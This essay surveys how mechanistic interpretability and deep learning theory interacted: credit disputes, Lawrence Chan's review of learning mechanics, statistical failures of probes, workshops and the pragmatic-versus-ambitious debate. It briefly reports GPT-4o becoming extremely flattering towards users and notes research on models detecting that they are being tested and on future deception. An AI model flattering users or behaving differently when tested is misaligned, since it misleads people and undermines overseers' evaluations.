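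Each complaint is only a sentence or two long, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected them, come from the older field themselves. But anyone can check who published a method first, and the complaint about activation patching is correct.

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces one activation with its value from another input. For example, a language model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If replacing an activation in the Colosseum run with its value from the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer to "Paris", that activation helps determine the city. In his popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda credited the technique to ROME, a paper from that year in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts stored in a language model. However, Jesse Vig's team and Atticus Geiger's team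 had both used it on neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME as not mechanistic in the guide.

Vig and Geiger lost some credit. It is less clear that interpretability researchers lost anything, since they had the method within two years anyway.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers may have lost more by not knowing how older methods had failed. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they responded with better baselines and limits on probe complexity. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in 2023, raise the same doubt. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that the autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Someone who knew the probing literature would have wanted that check early, though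 they might not have run it.

The newcomers also added to earlier work. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads, but the induction circuit showed how two heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say this finding excited the older field. *Unboxing the Black Box* concludes that the clash led to a productive dialogue in which both sides began to combine their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe are more cautious, seeing signs of unity but writing that sharing the word "mechanistic" has not fully united the two communities.

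The quarrel is only weak evidence of how far interpretability was from theory, since theorists had published little that a circuits paper could repeat. Researchers who didn't read work in the fields closest to theirs may still have read work in more distant ones, and some evidently found mathematics easier to take in than linguistics. The Anthropic team knew the compressed sensing literature and adapted a result about linear networks for its toy model of superposition.

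### The branch that Lawrence Chan missed

In April 2026, Lawrence Chan, who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC, reviewed the theory paper on learning mechanics by Simon and colleagues. Chan has experience in both mathematics and interpretability. METR's *Lawrence Chan* page lists earlier research on mechanistic interpretability at Redwood Research, and Chan co-wrote the modular addition paper with Nanda and the paper on how much a network can compute in superposition.

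In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan recommended that serious interpretability researchers at least skim the paper but rejected its main claim. Chan wrote that learning mechanics had mostly led to further work in learning mechanics, which explained phenomena people already knew about. Chan's exception was hyperparameter transfer, which Chan thought could also be worked out by experiment or from a simple toy model. Chan also objected that the programme had no prospect of finding the algorithm inside any particular network, which is what ambitious interpretability researchers want.

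Chan later posted *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A comment by Dmitry Vaintrob had led to private conversations, and Chan had gone back to the papers that Simon and colleagues cite. Those papers included a branch of theory that Chan had missed entirely.

Two groups of theorists called their work "mean-field theory". One, which includes Mei and colleagues, studied how the units of a two-layer network change during training. The other, at Google Brain, studied how signals pass forwards and backwards through a deep network before training begins. Chan knew about the two-layer work but not the Google Brain work, and guessed that this was because the shared name made the two-layer work seem like all of mean-field theory.

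The Google Brain group could calculate, for example, how the size of a signal changes as it passes through a very wide ReLU network with no biases and random weights. Let s be the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of inputs to each unit. Each layer multiplies the average squared signal by s/2, because ReLU removes half of it. If s is 2, the signal keeps its size. If s is 1.8, the average squared signal after 50 layers is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its original value, and if s is 2.2, it is about 117 times as large. A deep network is therefore hard to train unless its starting weights are close to the right size.

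Greg Yang, who developed Tensor Programs, had worked with members of this group and built on their method. Chan had credited μP to one brilliant person but now saw it as the product of a research tradition whose results built on one another and whose predictions held up in practice. Chan wrote that this "deserves more credit than what I was giving the field".

Much of the original criticism remained. Chan still thought theorists were far from explaining why large networks generalize or which features they learn. The random-label experiment and Nagarajan and Kolter's result were still strong evidence against the older bounds, and nothing in the newly discovered branch resolved the problems they raised. When a reader said that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any understanding relevant to safety, Chan largely agreed.

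Chan's admission is good evidence that a capable interpretability researcher could miss a major part of theory for years. It is weaker evidence of harm, because although Chan had misjudged a field, the post doesn't mention any project that went wrong as a result. The confusion also arose from two groups of theorists using the same name, so a theorist could make the same mistake. Even the correction left out a 2018 paper by Matthews and colleagues, who proved one of the results it described at the same time as the team it credited. Chan added a footnote after a commenter pointed this out.

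The mistake was also easy to correct. It took a reference list, a comment and a few conversations, all within days. If other gaps are as easy to close, researchers have little excuse for not closing them.

### Simplified data

Theorists also lost something. Simon and colleagues write that much of classical deep learning theory relied on highly simplified models of data, which left a gap between its predictions and what people saw in practice. For example, if every input is a list of independent random numbers, it contains no meaningful repetition, so an induction head would not help the network. A theorist who used only such data could not have predicted that induction heads would form.

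Interpretability researchers gave theorists phenomena to explain that depend on the structure of the data. Simon and colleagues credit this research with prompting theories of modular addition and induction heads, as well as work on the shapes that features form when the things they represent are correlated. They still list a theory of natural data as an open problem.

The separation is not to blame for all of this. Theorists chose simple data because they could prove things about it, and there were no language-model circuits to study before 2021. A commenter on Chan's review argued that the missing complexity must lie in the data, because sophisticated theory had so much trouble connecting to frontier models. Chan replied that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that generalization depends on what a network is trained to learn. If so, theorists knew that data mattered years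 before interpretability researchers gave them examples, but they lacked a tractable problem.

### Findings that did not last

Critics of interpretability describe a cycle in which a method produces striking results, attracts a lot of work and then fails a stricter test. Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders both partly fit this pattern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such failures. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity in response. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. In 100 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance even if there is no real effect.

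The paper repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected analysis found parts of the untrained network that seemed to track whether a review was positive. A simple probe also predicted a review's sentiment better than chance. It could do so because even a random network gives each word its own vector, and a probe can learn which vectors go with praise. So a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

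Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy false positives. A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. Suppose two attention heads can each produce the right answer alone. Switching off either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed a version of this problem, noting that an analysis can find a real causal pathway without showing whether others contribute. They added that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, not behaviour over a long answer.

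Results can also depend on the details of the experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that researchers who report one circuit without measuring its variability may become too confident that a model is safe. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how a probe for cats could fail. A model might represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor in different directions, so a probe trained in one context could miss the others.

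Closer contact with theory might have helped with one question behind these failures, that of when an explanation is unique, which mathematicians had studied for sparse coding. Simon and colleagues name four assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on: features are directions, circuits sit in particular places, only a few are active at once, and complex mechanisms are built from simpler ones. They want theorists to work out when each assumption holds. Theorists have not yet done this, so there was no finished answer for interpretability researchers to overlook.

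The other failures have little to do with deep learning theory. Correcting for multiple tests is ordinary statistics. Neuroscientists and psychologists made similar mistakes in fields with long-established journals, and saliency maps spread through mainstream machine learning conferences. Weak evidence has harmed interpretability, but the separation from theory explains only a small part of the problem.

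### Potts's reply to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) answered critics who dismiss the field altogether. Potts wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized. Some critics think networks are too complex to understand. Potts replied that engineers built these systems and can inspect every part of them, while biologists make progress on systems that nobody designed. Other critics say interpretability never improves a model, and Potts listed cases where it had. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualizing networks to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to new designs such as H3.

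This defence relies on a broad definition of interpretability. Potts includes informal study of how networks behave, including the work that let language models handle longer texts. The field has clearly been useful by that standard, but a sceptic about circuits could accept every example without changing their mind.

Potts conceded that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery or got a warning from one, which is the point that matters most to safety funders. Potts still thought interpretability could help with safety in the long run and wanted researchers to "double down on really deep theoretical work". In the essay, Potts discusses causal theories but not generalization bounds or infinite-width limits, and so is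 asking for work on foundations rather than for the existing work of deep learning theorists.

### The case for keeping a distance

The strongest argument that the separation helped is that the theory available around 2020 would have been little help in studying a network's internals. Its best-known results on generalization were negative, and its most successful account of training described networks that learn no features. The founders of circuit research skipped this material and found curve detectors. Mastering it first would have taken a student a year or more and would not have taught them how to find one.

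Chan made a stronger version of the argument in the comments on the review. Toy models of superposition, Chan wrote, had "arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory", because at least one leading AI company used variants of sparse autoencoders in production. Chan added that the more mathematical work on computing in superposition, which Chan had helped to write, was not the productive part.

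The example supports separation less than it seems to, because the toy model and sparse autoencoders both drew on older mathematics. Use in production also shows only that a company finds the method worth running, not that its features are real. The example does support the freedom to choose one's own questions, since nobody on the Anthropic team had to prove a generalization bound before asking how a network stores features.

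Interpretability researchers' freedom to study problems without a realistic chance of a proof probably helped theorists too. Without it, interpretability researchers might never have looked for induction heads in language models, and theorists would have had fewer things to explain.

Speed also had value, because researchers could post a result while it was still useful to others working on the same model. In one small example, Chan published a critical judgement, met objections and withdrew part of it in less than a week. A journal might not have refereed the original review in that time. But the same speed let Chan publish the dismissal before reading the relevant papers.

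Researchers can borrow another field's results without adopting its questions. Gromov read a forum post about modular addition and continued doing physics, and the Anthropic team read about compressed sensing and continued studying language models. The two communities could therefore have read each other's work and still had these benefits, which seem to have come mostly from working on different problems. The losses seem to have come mostly from not reading that work.

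### Measuring the delay

However, reading takes time, which makes the losses hard to estimate. Suppose a theory paper takes four hours to read and one in fifty saves an interpretability researcher a month, or about 160 hours. Reading all fifty takes 200 hours, so a researcher working alone would lose time, while two who split the reading and shared what they learned would save more than they spent. These numbers are invented, but critics who point to a useful paper that everyone missed leave out the time it takes to read the papers that don't help. Some ideas, perhaps including polytopes, may have been rightly neglected.

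Nobody can rerun the years since 2020 with the two fields in closer contact. Researchers could, however, measure how long a result takes to find its first use in the other field. A few cases give an idea of the range:

| Result | Early use in the other field | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding separates word senses (2016) | Anthropic's report on sparse autoencoders (2023) | 7 years |
| Neural networks described as splines (2018) | Conjecture's polytope proposal (2022) | 4 years |
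| Margin proof for modular addition (2023) | McCracken and colleagues' study of deeper networks (2025) | 2 years |
| Anthropic's study of induction heads (2022) | Models by Bietti's team and by Reddy (2023) | 1 year |
| Forum post on modular addition (August 2022) | Gromov's explicit weights (January 2023) | 5 months |

In these cases, theorists used interpretability results sooner than interpretability researchers used theoretical ones. Five hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, and the comparison is biased. In 2016 there was no circuit research that could use a paper on word senses, so it would be fairer to measure that delay from 2020, which reduces it to three years. The table also leaves out every result that the other field has never used. A proper study would draw results at random from both fields and count the unused ones as delays that haven't ended, as medical researchers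 do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

It would also need a baseline, because ideas spread slowly even between closely related research communities. Activation patching took about two years to get from NLP researchers into Nanda's guide, where it appeared with the wrong name attached.

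## Attempts to bring the communities together, 2023 to 2026

The first attempt to close the gap came from NLP researchers, whose method the newcomers had credited to someone else. Attempts to involve theorists came later, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

### A panel, a rule change and new workshops

Yonatan Belinkov complained about the newcomers but also asked them to submit to computational linguistics conferences. In a 2023 post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he argued that meeting there would help the field grow, even if people disagreed about methods. That December, BlackboxNLP, the workshop he had helped found, put some of the newcomers on a panel to discuss the divide.

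The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2023) list mechanistic interpretability among the workshop's topics and report 66 submissions. The organizers accepted 29 as full papers and 17 as abstracts, but these figures don't show how many came from the newcomers. Nanda conceded at the panel that the newcomers were moving towards academic conferences but had not reached the specialist NLP ones.

One obstacle was the anonymity period that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) used to impose, during which authors could not post a paper under their own names. People who shared results online as soon as they had them could hardly comply. ACL adopted a new policy on January 12, 2024, five weeks after the panel. Authors must still leave their names off the submission, but they may post and discuss the work elsewhere. ACL only asks them not to overpublicize it, so that reviewers won't know who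 wrote the paper.

When Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote about the policy that October, they still saw little movement towards the NLP conferences. By Moshkovitz and colleagues' count, more than a quarter of the explainability papers at ACL's main conference were mainly mechanistic by 2025. It is hard to tell how much progress this represents, because they have no earlier figure for the same conference and many NLP researchers had begun to call their own work mechanistic.

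The newcomers preferred to start their own workshops at machine learning conferences. The organizers' forum post, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, presented the first one as a sign that academics were starting to take the field seriously. It invited negative results and work that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. The second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third.

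The call for papers for the third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML 2026, included "theoretical foundations" as well as methods and applications. Authors could submit papers that another conference had accepted or was still reviewing, so a theorist could take part without writing anything new.

Smaller meetings mixed the subjects more. The 2024 programme in NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* includes a talk on the hypothesis that differently trained networks converge on similar representations. Simon and colleagues later counted this hypothesis as evidence for a theory of deep learning. David Krueger, who had criticized AI safety researchers for not writing papers, sat on a panel at the 2024 workshop.

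Some theorists organized the *Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning*, first held at NeurIPS 2024. The workshop promotes controlled experiments that can confirm or refute existing theories. It also aims to unite researchers "currently scattered in several subfields". The keynote speakers for the 2026 meeting included David Bau, who works on interpretability, and Richard Baraniuk, who had described neural networks as splines.

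None of these organizers appears to have published how many participants came from each field, or how many papers came out of the meetings. The figure of 600 shows that interpretability is popular, but not whether any of those people came from outside the field.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025 a leading interpretability team, at Google DeepMind, turned away from the kind of explanation that theory might support. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", and called on others to join it. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems.

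The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Google DeepMind still allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a chosen direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

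Leo Gao of OpenAI answered in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the ambitious programme's death "have been greatly exaggerated". Gao still wants to fully understand how networks work, and thinks researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would change, especially before they had the theories.

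The ambitious camp more obviously needs theory, because a complete explanation of a network requires knowing what counts as a feature and when a circuit is complete. Pragmatists can ignore both questions if a probe detects the bad behaviour.

But pragmatists have a theoretical problem too, which is when success on a proxy will carry over to the real task. Suppose a team tries 20 methods on a proxy task with 200 examples and keeps the best. A standard bound gives a 95% chance that all 20 measured accuracies are within

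√(ln(2 × 20/0.05) / (2 × 200)) ≈ 0.13

of their true values, or 13 percentage points. This is uniform convergence, the argument that failed for large networks, and it works here because there are only 20 candidates. It says nothing about examples of a different kind, such as deception by a future model, and those are the ones a safety team worries about most. Learning theorists study that problem as well, though they have no general answer to hand over.

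### Calls for firmer foundations

Other researchers wanted interpretability to state its claims more carefully, whichever camp made them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, from February 2026, has authors from both NLP interpretability and the mathematics of sparse autoencoders. It sorts claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question and works through the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

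- If certain activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the researcher can say that the change has this effect on the prompts tested, but not that it will work against new tricks.
- If the researcher can show which change would have made the model refuse one particular request that it answered, the claim holds for that request. Extending it to other requests takes a model of the mechanism.

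Researchers often make claims at a higher level than their evidence supports. For example, a sparse autoencoder finds a set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but this doesn't show that the model uses those directions or that no other set would do as well. The paper treats the pragmatic turn as a reasonable response to such problems, but argues that researchers still need causal assumptions to show when results on proxy tasks should generalize.

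*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes a publishing rule that would require authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. Its main example is a well-known 2023 study of how GPT-2 determines who received something in a sentence. The study used activation patching but didn't state when patching identifies the right circuit. A year later, other researchers showed that a simple form of patching can pick out a direction that the behaviour doesn't depend on.

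Statisticians have also proposed methods for interpretability research. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests a measure, similar to R² in regression, of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, and statistical corrections for screening thousands of neurons at once.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalization, which physicists use to describe one system at several scales, to neural networks. The aim is to ignore fine detail in a network while limiting how much the ignored detail can matter.

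A row of tiny magnets shows the idea. Each points up or down, and neighbours tend to point the same way, with a correlation of 0.8. If we remove every second magnet, the new neighbours were originally two places apart, so their correlation is 0.8², or 0.64. Repeating the step gives 0.41, 0.17 and 0.03. By then the remaining magnets are almost independent, and a physicist can ignore the force between them and calculate the size of the error. Physicists call a quantity "irrelevant" if it shrinks as this step is repeated and "relevant" if it grows.

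Sparse autoencoders already show something similar, according to Greenspan and colleagues. A small one may have a single feature for scientists, which a larger one splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others. But networks lack the natural notion of distance that magnets have. Scale in a language model could mean the length of a passage, the strength of a pattern in its activations or something nobody has measured yet. Greenspan and colleagues say that finding the right scale is part of the work, so their proposal is still a research plan without guarantees.

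The plan was at least written jointly. Its 12 authors include physicists at several universities and Dmitry Vaintrob, who had argued that single polytopes are mostly noise but averages over them can be informative. Greenspan is also a contact for *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, a five-day workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 2026 that followed an earlier one in October. The list of featured speakers includes Belinkov, three of the learning mechanics paper's authors, and Logan Riggs Smith, who co-wrote one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models.

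### Learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning

That paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, appeared the same month and is the most direct offer of cooperation from theorists so far. Its 14 authors include Arthur Jacot, who found the tangent kernel limit, and Blake Bordelon, who helped explain grokking as late feature learning. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will serve as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They add a third level, psychology, for the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. In their scheme, interpretability is the middle level and connects the other two.

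They think one way theorists could help interpretability researchers is to make the field's four common assumptions precise and find out when each holds. These assumptions are that features are directions (linear representation), that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network (locality), that each feature or circuit matters for only a few inputs (sparsity), and that networks build complex computations from simpler ones (compositionality).

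Each of these assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. A network could spread a fact so thinly across its layers that no single part holds it. A feature for "this text is in English" would be active on most of the text an English chatbot processes. A network that memorized its answers one by one would have no simpler parts to find. Interpretability researchers usually can't tell beforehand whether an assumption holds for the model they are studying. Simon and colleagues would like theorists to derive this from the training process and the statistics of the data.

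The second way is to explain how mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues borrow from Naomi Saphra, who had applied the saying "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution" to neural networks. Someone who looks only at a finished network may puzzle over a part that was useful early in training and then stayed, just as a biologist who looks only at living animals will struggle to explain the human appendix.

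In return, interpretability gives theorists specific phenomena to explain, as it already has with induction heads and the waves in modular addition. Simon and colleagues also ask whether training produces the sparse features and circuits that interpretability researchers find because it favours the simplest function that fits the data. If so, this bias towards simple functions would answer a question from each field.

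Most of the help so far has gone from interpretability to theory. Simon and colleagues can name several theories that grew out of interpretability findings, but they offer interpretability researchers mainly a list of open problems, including how to define a feature. They also opened a website with tutorials, a longer list of open questions and a Discord group, which makes it easier for interpretability researchers to ask theorists for help.

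### Objections on the forum

In *Quick Paper Review*, Lawrence Chan objected partly that the theory aims too low. Physics covers everything that biology does, at least in principle, but learning mechanics leaves out the algorithm inside any particular network. Chan therefore thought that even complete success would fall short of a theory of deep learning. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title but less fair to the paper itself, which says that the theory should not try to describe everything.

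Chan also said that the intended readers had little hope for a theory of deep learning. Apart from three or four research groups, independent AI safety researchers had "long since given up" on one, and engineers had told Chan that academic theories of this kind were no use for large language models. But Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, says that μP is used for training at that scale.

The commenter who thought the missing complexity lay in the data compared the successes of deep learning theory to the discovery that a firing neuron must set off about one other neuron on average. With fewer, the activity dies out, and with more, it becomes a seizure. This discovery is true and useful, but it doesn't explain what a brain is thinking about, which would require a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is clearly closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows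 how to work this out from the three loss functions alone.

The commenter appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no way of learning beats any other when averaged over every possible task. For example, if a sequence begins 0, 1, 0, 1 and every continuation is equally likely, no method can guess the next number better than chance. A method that predicts that patterns will repeat does well only if they do. Chan replied that the theorems are just as much about the learner as about the data, since a rock can't generalize from any amount of data. Chan also asked why a theory of data would be more useful than the theory of learning had been.

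Chan is right about the theorems. They show that success depends on a match between the learner and the data, so they can't be used to decide which of the two to study. Simon and colleagues anticipated the objection and say that both theories are necessary, so the commenter's complaint is closer to a disagreement about priorities than a reason to reject the programme.

Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that the big advances will probably come from people working with AI, and that human overseers will need a theory they can understand. Chan found this their weakest reply, mainly because Chan doubted that present theory is useful. AI systems that can prove hard theorems make one part of a theorist's work easier. But they help most when someone has already stated what to prove, and in interpretability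 often no one has. For example, a proof that features are sparse would first need a definition of a feature.

### Circles of weekdays

*The Neural Geometry Series*, which the interpretability company Goodfire began in May 2026, gave theorists another reason to look at the first of the four assumptions. The series collects cases where a network represents related concepts along a curve or a curved surface. For example, representations of the days of the week form a circle, and a model trained on DNA contains a version of the tree of life.

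Curved representations matter when someone tries to control a model by changing its activations. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. A straight line between them passes through the inside of the circle, and its midpoint is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. The model has probably never produced an activation there. Moving around the circle instead goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Goodfire's researchers report that steering along the curve changes a model's behaviour more cleanly than steering in a straight line.

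Theorists can say something about why the circle is there. Simon and colleagues cite several studies of how correlations in data shape the geometry of features, one of them by a team that includes their co-author Dhruva Karkada. A simple version of such an argument starts with a table of how often texts mention two days together. Let the score be 3 for a day with itself, 2 for neighbouring days, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. Because the score depends only on the distance between the days, the table's basic patterns are waves around the week. A wave that goes round k times has the strength

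3 + 4cos(2πk/7) + 2cos(4πk/7).

For k = 1, 2 and 3 this gives 5.05, 0.31 and 0.64. (The k = 0 pattern is the strongest, but it is the same for every day, so it can't be used to distinguish them.) A network with room for only one wave should keep the k = 1 wave. That wave has a cosine part and a sine part, so each day gets two coordinates, and the seven days lie on a circle.

In this example, one could predict from the data how the linear assumption fails, which is the kind of result Simon and colleagues hope for. The failure may also be only partial, since another team in the series reconstructed curved shapes from the straight directions of sparse autoencoders. That team also built a method that searches for such shapes automatically. A third team found a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by manipulating circles, much as small networks trained on modular addition do.

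Not everyone considered the curves a new discovery. In a 2024 post that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, Tim Davidson had called it both exciting and concerning to watch interpretability researchers "rediscover manifolds" in real time, and recommended earlier work that would let them skip some steps.

### Mathematicians and shared grants

Mathematicians who were not involved in the earlier disputes have begun to take an interest in interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretability* describes a workshop that IPAM, the mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, planned for the week of August 31, 2026. The organizers wanted people from mathematics, physics and computer science to discuss the limits of interpretability and how to state its goals formally. They included Terence Tao, who helped develop compressed sensing, and Alexander Oldenziel, who works for Coefficient Giving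 (formerly Open Philanthropy). In a separate 2026 workshop, EnCORE made the case for interpretability to theoretical computer scientists, whose interests include guarantees and abstraction.

Grants may do more than meetings to bring the two fields together, because they pay people to spend months on the other field's questions. The British Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution both fund mathematical work on alignment. Theorists have to do more to get such funding than to attend a workshop, since they must explain how their mathematics would make AI systems safer. Both programmes are recent, so researchers have had little time to publish joint papers.
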